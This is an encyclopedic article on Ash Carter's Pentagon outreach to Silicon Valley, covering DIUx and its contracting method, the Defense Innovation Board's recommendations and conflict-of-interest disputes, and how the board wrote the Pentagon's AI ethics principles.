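# Ash Carter's Silicon Valley outreach: DIUx, the Defense Innovation Board and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

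## Carter's Silicon Valley office, DIUx

Ashton "Ash" Carter (1954–2022) was US Secretary of Defense under President Barack Obama from February 2015 to January 2017. He used the post to rebuild ties between Silicon Valley's technology companies and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025. In 2015 he opened a Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx). In 2016 he created the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists chaired by Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. The board proposed five ethical principles for military AI in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted an amended version in February 2020.

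Carter held a doctorate in theoretical physics. He ran the Pentagon's acquisition office from 2009 to 2011 and served as Deputy Secretary, the second-ranking post, from 2011 to 2013. The thinking behind DIUx predated both jobs. In 2001, as a professor, he published an article, "Keeping the Technological Edge". In a podcast interview, Christopher Kirchhoff, whom Carter later made one of DIUx's leaders, said the article argued that the civilian technology market was outgrowing the defence market and that the military would have to become a "fast follower" of commercial invention (Goldsmith, Kirchhoff and Patja (2024), *Christopher Kirchhoff on How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Future*).

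Start-ups in the mid-2010s had good reasons to avoid the Pentagon, according to Kirchhoff. A large contract under the federal purchasing rules took 18 to 24 months, longer than a young company could wait before showing its investors revenue. The Pentagon required its own form of accounting, so a firm that also sold to ordinary customers had to keep two sets of books and expect audits. A start-up that won a small first contract could still lose the production order that would make the effort profitable to a larger rival. Venture capitalists generally believed, he said, that start-ups seeking government work should do so without their money.

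The rules were meant to hold down prices. Only a handful of firms can build a stealth fighter and only one customer buys it, so competition does little to limit the price, and the Pentagon relies on detailed specifications and auditors instead. Those safeguards are a heavy burden for a small software company, and they slow procurement. The F-35 fighter's design dates from 2001, but the aircraft did not become fully operational until 2016.

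### The Stanford lecture

Carter announced DIUx on 23 April 2015 in a Stanford University lecture titled "Rewiring the Pentagon", which the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation* quotes at length. He began with examples of how Silicon Valley had benefited from public money. GPS started as a defence project, Apple's assistant Siri grew out of research funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and Google's self-driving cars came out of a DARPA competition. Companies had then developed these inventions much further. But he warned that enemies could now also use the technologies with which the US military aimed cruise missiles and jammed air defences. Stanford News' *At Stanford, Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter unveils cyber strategy* quotes him as saying these were "available to the highest bidder". In response, he proposed that the Pentagon form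 partnerships with the companies.

He made the argument more briefly a year later, in a text dated 11 May 2016 that Harvard's Belfer Center hosts under the title *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*. He wrote that when he began his career in physics, most important technology originated in America, and the government sponsored much of it. Since then, far more of it had become commercial, and "the technology base is global". He added that on his first trip to Silicon Valley as Secretary, he learned that no predecessor had visited in almost 20 years.

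The Pentagon still had a large research and development budget, which Carter put at about $72 billion, more than double what Intel, Apple and Google together had spent the year before. But Kirchhoff said that federal research spending had stayed roughly level since the cuts at the end of the Cold War, while private spending had climbed steeply, and the Pentagon had few ways of buying what private research produced.

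Technology companies also had little goodwill toward the government. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had revealed that American intelligence was tapping the links between technology companies' data centres, and some of those companies lost foreign customers as a result. Kirchhoff recalled that Google would not host Carter on its campus. The Department of Defense's itinerary, released before the trip, included Facebook and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

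### Opening and relaunch

Carter gave DIUx a modest job in the lecture. It would scout for new technologies, build relationships and act as a local contact point for the rest of the department. Helping start-ups find defence work would come "down the road". Active-duty military and civilian staff would run the office, with reservists who already lived in the area. It opened in Mountain View in August 2015, without the contracting method it later became known for. Carter did not ask for $30 million to invest in companies until the following year's budget.

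After eight months, Carter could point to contacts with more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and nearly two dozen projects in a funding pipeline. But *The Pentagon Reboots Its Silicon Valley Outpost* (Syeed, Bloomberg, 2016) reported three contracts for the 20 projects in the pipeline. Carter had set up the office to meet companies, but they wanted a buyer for their products. Kirchhoff, who visited in that period, said in ChinaTalk's *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents* that he sat on a folding chair for the briefing and was glad not to work there. Carter sent Todd Park, a former White House chief technology officer, to find out what was wrong.

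On 11 May 2016 Carter returned to Mountain View to announce "DIUx 2.0". He moved the founding director, George Duchak, back to the Pentagon and put a group of partners in charge. Raj Shah, an F-16 pilot in the National Guard who had co-founded a cybersecurity company, became managing partner. The other partners included Kirchhoff, who had worked on the National Security Council; Isaac Taylor, from Google's research arm; and Vishaal Hariprasad, another veteran and security entrepreneur. Doug Beck, an Apple vice president and Navy reservist, took over a new reserve unit. Carter also announced a second office, in Boston, and a third, in Austin, was operating by the end of the year. DIUx would now report directly to him. Clark and Freedberg (2016) observed in *SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0; Cans Current Leadership* that this arrangement largely bypassed the traditional acquisition system.

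Shah and Kirchhoff had negotiated one further power before they accepted. If a Pentagon policy or procedure, though not a law, blocked their work, they could ask whoever was responsible for it to waive it. That person or office had 14 days to respond, and a refusal went straight to Carter. Kirchhoff told ChinaTalk that this was the unit's most important tool in its early days, because anyone who wanted to obstruct it now had to explain why to the Secretary. He also described asking the office that writes Pentagon charters, whose record was 18 months, to produce one for DIUx in three weeks. The charter missed Carter's deadline but arrived a few weeks later.

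### Resistance in Congress and the Pentagon

Congress had begun to object to DIUx before the relaunch. In April 2016, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed limiting the unit's funds, as Bertuca (2016) reported in *House committee wants to put brakes on Carter's Silicon Valley unit*. The committee called DIUx a helpful step but criticized its "pinpoint focus on one geographic region" and its significant spending at so early a stage (U.S. House of Representatives, 2016). These concerns were fair, given that the office had three contracts.

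Kirchhoff describes a rougher fight over the appropriation. Two days after the relaunch, he told Goldsmith and colleagues, a contact on Capitol Hill warned Shah that congressional staff had cut DIUx's budget for the next year to zero. He and Shah flew to Washington to meet the two aides responsible. One wanted more of the money to go to Indiana, and they replied that a unit set up to buy from start-ups would naturally spend most of its budget in California. The other, by Kirchhoff's account, was angry that Carter had refused him a military aircraft for a delegation's trip abroad. Kirchhoff was a party to the dispute, and this is his side of it. Congress restored the money, $30 million for the first full year. However, the final defence policy bill limited DIUx to 80 per cent of its budget until the Secretary reported on its charter and spending, according to Defense Daily's *Congress Checks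 Rapid Expansion Of DIUx Tech Outreach*. The Austin office partly met the complaint about geography, as Nextgov's *DIUx moving forward in Austin as Congress tightens leash* (2016) pointed out.

Some of the obstruction inside the Pentagon was petty. Administrative staff under the department's chief weapons buyer cut off the two men's government credit cards while they were on their way to those meetings. A more serious case involved Capella Space, a start-up whose small radar satellites could see through cloud and darkness and might have tracked North Korea's mobile missiles. Carter and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed $50 million to DIUx for a deal. Kirchhoff said the money never came because a large contractor's spy satellite programme, years late and billions over budget, was up for approval in Congress, and officials feared that a cheap alternative would weaken support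 for it.

When Carter left office in January 2017, the relaunched DIUx lost the guarantee it had depended on. It survived because his successor, James Mattis, chose to keep it. Axios' *Saving a key bridge between Pentagon, Silicon Valley from the axe* (2024) draws on *Unit X*, Shah and Kirchhoff's book about their time at DIUx, and recounts how the investors Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman pleaded the unit's case to Mattis. At a press conference the next day, Mattis said that he "enthusiastically" embraced the unit and that it would grow. The Pentagon later dropped "experimental" from the name, making it DIU.

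### How a purchase worked

The unit's most lasting product was a method of purchasing technology. Lauren Dailey, its first full-time acquisition specialist, was reading the new defence authorisation act when she noticed a sentence in section 815 about other transaction agreements. These are contracts outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, and the government had used them since the early space programme. They had been of limited use to start-ups because a successful trial had no set next step. The new provision let the Pentagon turn a successful prototype directly into a production contract. Dailey and her colleagues took the idea to the department's lawyers and acquisition officials, and had approval in just over two weeks.

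They called the procedure a commercial solutions opening. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the steps and the time DIU allows for them:

1. A military organisation brings DIU a problem. DIU's staff work out what it needs, check that a commercial market exists, and publish a broadly worded problem statement in place of a list of specifications.
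2. Companies send a short pitch, typically no more than five pages or 15 slides. This round takes about ten days. DIU and its military partner then invite the most promising companies to present, ask the successful ones for proposals and negotiate, all within 60 to 90 days.
3. The chosen companies build and test prototypes under other transaction agreements, over 12 to 24 months.
4. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may award its maker a follow-on production contract without a second competition, provided that the prototype award was itself competitive.

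A broad problem statement can attract many proposals. DIU received 132 for a project to link government and commercial satellites into something like an internet in space, and had signed nine agreements by September 2023. Step four has no time limit and can be the slowest. Two companies finished prototypes of a small undersea drone for the Navy in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023. DIU has little control over this stage because the armed service that wants the product must fund it from its own long-term budget. The services and other partners also supplied more than 90 per cent of the money for the prototypes.

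### Refuelling plans in Qatar

The best-documented early project is Jigsaw, a program for planning aerial refuelling. In 2016 the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar was directing the air war against Islamic State. Its planners matched tankers with the aircraft that would need fuel each day, using magnetic pucks and marker lines on a whiteboard. Members of the Defense Innovation Board saw the whiteboard that October while touring bases with Shah. Schmidt asked the centre's commander what his biggest concern was, and the commander said he did not want anyone to erase the whiteboard. The story comes from *Making the Kessel Run* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2022), by the commander of the software unit that grew out of the project.

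The people in Qatar already knew about the problem that Schmidt usually gets the credit for spotting. Robert Vincent, an Air Force major, found in his case study *Innovating Informational Solutions During Operation Inherent Resolve* (2020) that the centre's own leaders had guided the visitors to the whiteboard. In about 2005 the Naval Postgraduate School had written the centre a planning program, but it stopped working after an operating-system upgrade because nobody had arranged to maintain it. Since then the Air Force had been waiting for contractors to modernise the entire centre in one package. By late 2016 the package's estimated development cost had risen from $374 million to $745 million, and no code had reached a user. The visitors added a willingness to pay for one piece of the job on its own.

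Shah called Colonel Enrique Oti, an officer at DIUx, the same night and committed $1 million. Oti recruited six airmen who could write code, whatever their rank, and put them to work with the planners in Qatar and with Pivotal, a Silicon Valley software company. The planners tried each version and said what they disliked, and the coders revised it. In Breaking Defense's *New DIUX Software Saves Air Force Millions Of Pounds Of Airborne Tanker Gas* (2017), Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air forces in the region, recalled three to five rounds of this. The software, Jigsaw, went into use in April 2017, four months after work began.

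The magazine article puts the cost at $1 million, while Major Vincent puts it at about $1.5 million. In *Cyber Airmen fuel innovation*, an Air Force account, Shirk quotes one of the coders as saying that five people used to spend 8 to 12 hours on a day's plan and that three people needed 4 to 5 hours afterwards, a fall from 40–60 person-hours to 12–15. Harrigian reported 350,000 pounds of fuel saved a week; the magazine article gives 400,000 to 500,000 pounds and one tanker fewer in the air, worth $750,000 to $1 million.

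The dollar figure probably covers more than fuel. Jet fuel weighs about 6.7 pounds a gallon, so the claimed saving works out to about $13 a gallon, several times the price on the ground. It presumably includes the cost of flying the extra tanker. Counting the full saving, the software repaid its cost in about two weeks, as Major Vincent states. Counting only fuel, at an assumed $3 a gallon, it would have taken about two months, which is still a bargain. The Air Force cancelled the $745 million programme that July.

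Jigsaw was unusual for DIUx, however, because airmen wrote it with a contractor's help and companies did not compete for it with pitches. It is good evidence for having small teams sit beside their users, but judging the contracting method requires looking at the unit's wider record.

### What the auditors found

GAO reported that DIU made 450 prototype awards from fiscal year 2016 to 2023, with combined obligations of about $1.7 billion. By DIU's own count, 62 of them, or 14 per cent, led to production. DIU gives its success rate as 51 per cent because it counts projects rather than awards, and only projects in which at least one company has finished its prototype. That method is defensible, since a project may pay several companies to try different approaches and some awards were still running. But the 51 per cent rate is not a start-up's chance of getting a production contract once it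 wins a DIU award. The production deals have a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, which is the most the Pentagon may spend under them, not the amount it has spent.

DIU was originally promoted for its speed, but it missed its own target. GAO calculated that 85 per cent of awards exceeded the 90-day goal, averaging about 172 days. Kirchhoff has spoken of contracts in 10 to 14 days. Six months is still far better than the 18 to 24 months he quotes for the ordinary route. William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it "can quickly prototype and deliver" commercial technology.

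GAO's main criticism was about how DIU measured success. Of DIU's five performance goals, only the two on speed had both a number and a deadline. For the rest, including the delivery of technology to troops, DIU counted what it had done without consistently saying how much would be enough. In August 2023 it adopted a more ambitious aim, called "DIU 3.0", of closing the military's most critical gaps by getting commercial technology into large-scale use. It planned to have measurable goals for this by February 2024 but had none in September 2024. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that a working group would draw up targets, but GAO still listed all six as open in late 2025.

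DIU and its component organisations received about $87 million in fiscal year 2022, $185 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. Congress added some $589 million of the 2024 sum beyond the Pentagon's request, for fielding technology, compared with zero in 2016. From 2018 DIU's director reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the Secretary, and a Hoover Institution chapter blames two successive under secretaries for the earlier flat budget. A December 2023 law restored the direct line to the Secretary that Carter had created.

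DIU's effect on the Pentagon's buying as a whole is more doubtful. Bill LaPlante, then the department's chief weapons buyer, advised anyone who heard an exciting story about DIU to "ask them when it's going into production", and in what numbers. Kirchhoff conceded to Goldsmith and colleagues that the complaint about scale was fair, since the overwhelming share of the budget still goes to traditional weapons programmes. But he noted that $30 million would not have bought one wing of an F-35, and that the Pentagon had since spent $70 billion through the contracting method that Dailey devised. If that figure is right, it is far more than DIU spent itself, and the method would be the largest effect of Carter's unit. In *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries*, a review of *Unit X*, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, nonetheless saw little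 sign that the department had moved away from its old way of acquiring major weapons.

### DIU in 2026

Beck, the reservist from Apple whom Carter had introduced in 2016, became DIU's director in 2023 and resigned in August 2025. Owen West, a Pentagon official from the first Trump administration, took over in 2026 and narrowed the unit's work. DIU had seven technology portfolios: artificial intelligence, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technologies. In July West reduced them to three, which *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (Bennet, 2026) lists as unmanned systems, "kill webs" (networks and sensors for finding and striking targets) and "10x" technologies. DIU had published its own guidelines on responsible AI development in 2021, but AI no longer has a separate portfolio.

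West's time in charge was short. Brandi Vincent (2026) reported in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* on 2 October that he was stepping aside to run the Pentagon's programme office for unmanned systems and help set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. His deputy, Travis Metz, a former venture capital investor who had led the Pentagon's billion-dollar Drone Dominance Program, became acting director. Metz reports directly to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

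## The Defense Innovation Board under Eric Schmidt

On 2 March 2016, two months before he relaunched DIUx, Carter announced that he would create a second link to the technology industry, an advisory board with Eric Schmidt as chairman. The Pentagon's statement, in CHIPS's *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), compared it to the Defense Business Board, which advised the department on private-sector business practice. The new board would give similar advice on innovation, in areas such as rapid prototyping, data analysis and cloud software. It would not discuss military operations or strategy.

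The board was a federal advisory committee, so the law required it to keep public records and hold open meetings unless it had specific grounds to close them. Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), it reported to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary and could only make recommendations; they "may act upon" its advice. No statute required the board to exist, so it would expire after two years unless the Secretary renewed it. Members received travel costs but no pay, and had to give their advice "free from conflict of interest". A Pentagon employee, the designated federal officer, had to call every meeting, approve its agenda and attend throughout. The board had a budget of about $600,000 a year and the equivalent of one full-time employee.

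Carter and Schmidt chose the members together. At a conference on the day of the announcement, Carter promised Schmidt "substantial latitude" in picking them, according to the transcript, Kleiner Perkins' *An Interview with Defense Secretary Ash Carter* (2016). By October the board had 15 members, including Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Instagram's chief operating officer Marne Levine and Milo Medin, a Google vice president. Others came from outside business, among them the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had commanded US special operations forces.

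Carter already had several advisory boards and had sat on two of them himself. The Defense Science Board had experts in weapons and defence research, and the Defense Policy Board had people with experience in foreign and defence policy. In *Secretary of Defense Speech*, Carter (2016) said he had chosen the new board's members for their record of innovation outside the department and wanted them to point out methods that had worked elsewhere. His example was "Hack the Pentagon", a programme that invited hackers to find and report weaknesses in the department's networks, as several large companies already did. He added that the military was not a company and could not copy everything companies did. One member of the new board, Michael McQuade, did come from the defence industry. He was a senior vice president at United Technologies, a major contractor.

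### The first recommendations

The board presented 11 interim recommendations at its first public meeting, held at the Pentagon on 5 October 2016. It approved the final versions on 9 January 2017, and the Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017) gives them in full. Three recommendations on staff called for a chief innovation officer, a military career track for computer scientists, and rewards for managers who experiment. Five on technology called for regular security tests of weapons software, a centre for AI and machine learning, access to the source code of systems built for the Pentagon, programmers at each major command, and a rapid move to cloud computing. The remaining three called for more use of waivers from the purchasing rules, more money for DIUx and similar units, and less paperwork.

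Carter accepted three of the ideas on 28 October, just over three weeks after the first meeting. The Pentagon would recruit more computer scientists, appoint a chief innovation officer and invest more in machine learning. Defense News (2016) noted that he did not back the board's proposal for a "digital ROTC", a version of the university officer-training programme for people with computing skills.

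Carter had little time to carry out any of this. At the January meeting, the board's executive director, Joshua Marcuse, said that Carter's staff had begun working out how to implement the three ideas (Ferdinando, 2017, *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations*). Carter left office 11 days later. Schmidt told reporters that the board continued "at the discretion of the secretary" and that he expected it to survive. Mattis kept both the board and DIUx.

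### From a virtual centre to the Joint AI Center

The AI recommendation had the clearest result, though the Pentagon took almost two years to act on it. GovAI's *JAIC* quotes the October 2016 proposal for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" to advance applied research in AI and machine learning. Carter ruled out a new physical institution and accepted a weaker version, a "virtual center of excellence" that would set ambitious goals and offer prizes to researchers who met them. DIUx would run the first competition, on computer vision. The board's final text in January still asked for a centre, and Marcuse said Carter had agreed to one, which went further than what Carter himself had said.

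Tadjdeh's *Pentagon Eyeing AI Center for Tech Development* reported that in April 2018 Schmidt told a congressional committee the proposed AI centre was "under review right now and I suspect will occur". On 27 June Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the Joint AI Center. Nextgov's *Pentagon Sets Big Goals for Its New AI Center* (2018) described it as the hub for all AI projects costing more than $15 million. In July the Pentagon asked the board to help write ethical principles for military AI.

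GovAI treats the center as the board's idea carried out. That is fair in that the board proposed a central organisation, but the board wanted a place to study AI, while the memo gave the center the job of delivering AI tools and coordinating their use across the department. Shanahan also made the decision 17 months after Carter left. Carter contributed mainly by setting up the board that made the proposal, since the version he approved himself had no central organisation.

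Besides the AI principles, the board's main product was *Software Is Never Done*, a 2019 study of how the Pentagon buys software, which Congress had requested. The study took about a year. It made 10 main recommendations and 16 further suggestions, according to FedScoop's *Michael McQuade*. As its title suggests, the study argued that useful software needs constant revision. The Pentagon had bought software much as it bought ships, fixing the requirements years ahead and waiting for a finished product. In 2020 it created a separate purchasing route for software that allowed for constant revision.

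### Conflicts of interest

Schmidt worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, for most of his time as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board. He was Alphabet's executive chairman until 2018 and a technical adviser until 2020. His salary as an adviser was $1 a year, but he still held $5.3 billion in Alphabet shares in May 2020, according to the New York Times article *‘I Could Solve Most of Your Problems’*.

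The board advised the Pentagon to move quickly to cloud services, which Google and Amazon both sold. Schmidt and Medin attended the meeting where the board approved this advice. The advice was sound, since the Pentagon was running 2,215 data centres, but it enlarged a market in which members' companies competed. By 2018 the Pentagon was planning a single cloud contract, JEDI, worth up to $10 billion.

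*How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a joint investigation by Fortune and ProPublica, described how the board's own ethics officer, Roma Laster, had tried to deal with conflicts of interest. Laster, a former Marine military police officer, was the board's designated federal officer. The investigation reported that Mattis had agreed to Schmidt's request for unrestricted travel, so members could go anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programmes. Laster feared that this would give some suppliers an unfair advantage, because three members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for United Technologies. At one briefing Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service for a data project. When told it was Amazon, he asked whether the staff had considered other providers, which Laster recorded as a "point of concern".

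When she asked how to apply the travel order, Schmidt threatened to go over her head to Mattis, according to a grievance she later filed. She was instructed never to speak to him again. Her boss told her that Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits".

Laster also objected to the treatment of Bezos. The Pentagon had named him to the board in 2016, but a year later he had not completed the background check for a security clearance. In August 2017 she warned Mattis's chief of staff that Mattis was about to swear Bezos in at Amazon's headquarters, which she considered an unusual favour. The Pentagon cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, but Mattis and Bezos still met that day, and Amazon executives presented their cloud service to Mattis. The Pentagon removed Laster from the board in November 2017 and denied her grievance. In January 2018, Ferdinando's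 *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* listed 13 members, and Bezos was not among them.

Google's work on Project Maven raised a further suspicion, that Schmidt had arranged it. In 2016 he had visited Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where dozens of people were watching drone video, and one of the visitors remarked that software could do most of the job. A little over a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract on Maven, which used image recognition to identify drone targets. Schmidt denied any part in it. In Defense One's *Eric Schmidt Didn’t Know That Google Was Working the Pentagon's AI Project* (2018), he said he had learned of Google's involvement from the press. Google and the Pentagon had agreed early on to a rule separating his work for the two. Nothing in the investigation contradicts him, and the order of events alone does not show that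 he arranged the contract.

The Pentagon told Bandler and colleagues that Mattis had not extended Schmidt's access, which it called "no more and no less" than under Carter. If that is right, Carter was responsible for the access that alarmed Laster. Mattis's former press secretary said that members needed full access to do their job and that Mattis had insisted on it. Amazon said that it had provided all the information requested and had heard that Bezos did not need a clearance. Schmidt declined an interview, and Google declined to comment on the record. A Silicon Valley supporter considered the dispute a typical case of bureaucrats using rules to slow change. But Michael Bayer, a former chairman of another Pentagon advisory board who had worked with Laster, praised her efforts to make sure the board "did the right thing".

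The investigation did not show that Schmidt steered a contract to Google. Google withdrew from the JEDI competition after its employees protested against Maven, and Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and divided its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The stronger criticism is that board members with ties to Google could learn what the Pentagon needed before it asked for bids, because they attended private meetings with defence officials that were closed to every other company. Tighter limits on travel would have had a drawback, however, since the refuelling software in Qatar began with a visit by the board.

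In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Secretary about reports that companies Schmidt had invested in had received Pentagon contracts worth millions of dollars. She argued that these investments and the lack of public disclosure made the board look like a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). The law makes the Secretary responsible for having members' interests reviewed, so her complaint was also about the Pentagon's supervision.

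Carter had his own connections to the people involved. Before he became Secretary, he rented an office at SBD Advisors, Sally Donnelly's consulting firm. The firm began advising Amazon's cloud business on Pentagon contracts in 2016. Donnelly was a Pentagon consultant under Carter and then a senior adviser to Mattis, for whom she organised a private dinner with Bezos. Her lawyer told Bandler and colleagues that she had met all her ethical and legal obligations and had no role in the JEDI contract. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* also notes that Carter later sat on the board of America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund that Schmidt supported.

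### The board after Schmidt

Schmidt stepped down in September 2020. Mark Sirangelo, a former executive of the defence contractor Sierra Nevada, succeeded him (Doubleday, 2020, *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon’s Defense Innovation Board*). Early in 2021 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's Defense Secretary, suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards for a review and dismissed most of their members. The Innovation Board resumed work in 2022 under Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

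In January 2025 Bloomberg's board recommended a larger budget and staff for DIU, which Carter had also created, so that the unit could guide companies new to defence from their first contact with the Pentagon to production. Albon (2025), in *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*, also reported a proposal to buy and field five to ten "game-changing" capabilities by the end of 2027. Several of the best-known members left just before President Trump's inauguration that month, although Breaking Defense's *Despite high-profile exits, most Defense Business, Innovation Boards intact* found that most of the board remained.

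A year later, on 29 January 2026, Hegseth approved the Defense Innovation Board's merger with the roughly 70-year-old Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) said the change would replace "indecisive overlapping groups" with a faster one. Carter had seen the two boards as having different jobs, with weapons scientists on the Defense Science Board and outsiders on the Defense Innovation Board.

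The Defense Innovation Board had met in public, with some closed sessions, while the Defense Science Board met in private. When Defense One asked which practice the new Science, Technology and Innovation Board would follow, the Pentagon did not say (*New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026). The new board is still a federal advisory committee, but it closed its meeting of 12–14 May 2026 because the discussions were classified. The agenda was whether to give a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific the status of a major test range, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Classification is a normal reason to close a meeting, and the subject was much closer to the Defense Science Board's traditional work than to the business methods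 that Carter had asked Schmidt's board to study.

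## How the board wrote the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

In July 2018, 18 months after Carter left office, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. Brendan McCord, the head of machine learning at DIUx, announced the request on 11 July at a public board meeting in Mountain View, according to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018). He was there to present the new Joint AI Center, and he wanted the principles before the end of the year.

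Marcuse, the board's executive director, said the work on the principles came from Mattis's instructions (ExecutiveGov, 2018). In a later interview, he said the demand had started with Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and that Mattis gave it "full and enthusiastic" support (Government Executive, *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War*, 2019).

Google had decided that spring to leave Project Maven. Some 4,000 of its employees had signed a petition against the project, and the company then promised not to develop AI for weapons. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) argued that the Pentagon commissioned the principles because it needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more revolts. Klare cited no official for this motive, but Marcuse came close to confirming it when he said he expected published guidelines to address "a lot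 of the concerns that partners and potential partners have raised".

Maven is only part of the explanation. The AI strategy that the Pentagon sent Congress in June 2018 already included a commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". Pentagon policy also had a gap, which Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, pointed out to Government Executive. Directive 3000.09 covered autonomy in weapons but not the many other uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence or choosing whom to promote. The Pentagon would probably have needed a broader policy once it had a central AI office, but Google's withdrawal made the policy urgent and gave it a second audience in the technology industry.

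### The 15-month study

Schmidt gave the work to the board's science and technology subcommittee. Its members wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside specialist who had published on human control of autonomous weapons. They produced a short report, the board's *AI Principles*, and a longer supporting document with the same main title that explains the reasoning and describes the study.

The subcommittee held three closed roundtables for experts in 2019, at Harvard in January, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It planned a public listening session alongside each one, but cancelled the Harvard session because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the legally required notices. At Stanford, members of the public could each speak for up to five minutes, and the board accepted written comments until 30 September, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military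 wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019).

The experts included Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. The board also invited sceptics, among them Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Klare. It consulted more than 100 people inside and outside the Pentagon and received almost 200 pages of public comments. In one of these, *FLI Comments to DIB on AI Principles for Defense* (2019), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, welcomed the project as "a critical next step". The Arms Control Association wanted firmer principles that required human control over every weapon system and automatic deactivation of any autonomous system that lost contact with its operators. The board later endorsed automatic shut-offs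 for systems that misbehave, but set no rule for systems that lose contact.

Pentagon staff had far more access than outsiders. A working group from about 25 of the department's organisations, along with officials from partner countries, met 13 times. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" a draft to see whether it would hamper operations. The board also tested the principles in a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses, and in a tabletop exercise based on realistic policy scenarios. The board had begun with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, and ended with five.

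### What the five principles mean

The principles cover both combat and office software. According to the Defense Department's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), they add to the law of war and the Pentagon's other rules, and the board meant them to address only questions those rules might miss.

Under the first principle, *responsible*, human beings remain answerable for what an AI system does. The Defense Innovation Board reasoned that a machine has no legal or moral standing, so responsibility has to rest with people, and it described three layers. Before hostilities, the people who design, buy and test a system are responsible for it, as are those who train its users. During hostilities, commanders and operators are responsible. Drawing on theories of consent, the board said a commander's decision to use a system must be voluntary, intentional and informed,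 so commanders need to know how the system behaves. After hostilities, the military can hold individuals to account for violations of the law of war, and the United States is responsible as a state for its forces' wrongful acts. The board saw a weakness in the first layer because the government protects some defence suppliers from liability for harm to third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks.

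Speed could also undermine human responsibility. If two opposing AI systems react to each other, they may escalate a confrontation before political leaders can find a way out. The board proposed a remedy modelled on the stock market's circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices reach a set threshold. To give people time to decide, a military equivalent might cap the amount of force a system can use, disconnect cyber systems from one another, or require several layers of authorisation.

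The board called its second principle *equitable* rather than "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage, one large enough to deter enemies from starting a fight. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* quotes Michael McQuade, who presented the principles at the public meeting, as saying that "in many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair". The principle was meant to prevent unintended bias that harms people, which the board expected to matter more in personnel offices than in combat. Software that learned from past promotions, for example, could repeat past prejudice. The board cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho, which had allocated disability benefits with a secret formula based on flawed data. A targeting system, on the other hand, should be deliberately biased towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

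*Traceable* means that experts can find out how a system was made and what it has done. During development, the makers should record where the data came from, who or what it covers, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Once a system is in use, the Pentagon should log who used it and for what purpose, to detect uses the designers never intended. Some systems keep learning from new data that nobody can fully record, so the board suggested periodically giving them hypothetical cases and keeping the answers. Small devices at the front may lack the storage for detailed logs, a problem the board left to further research.

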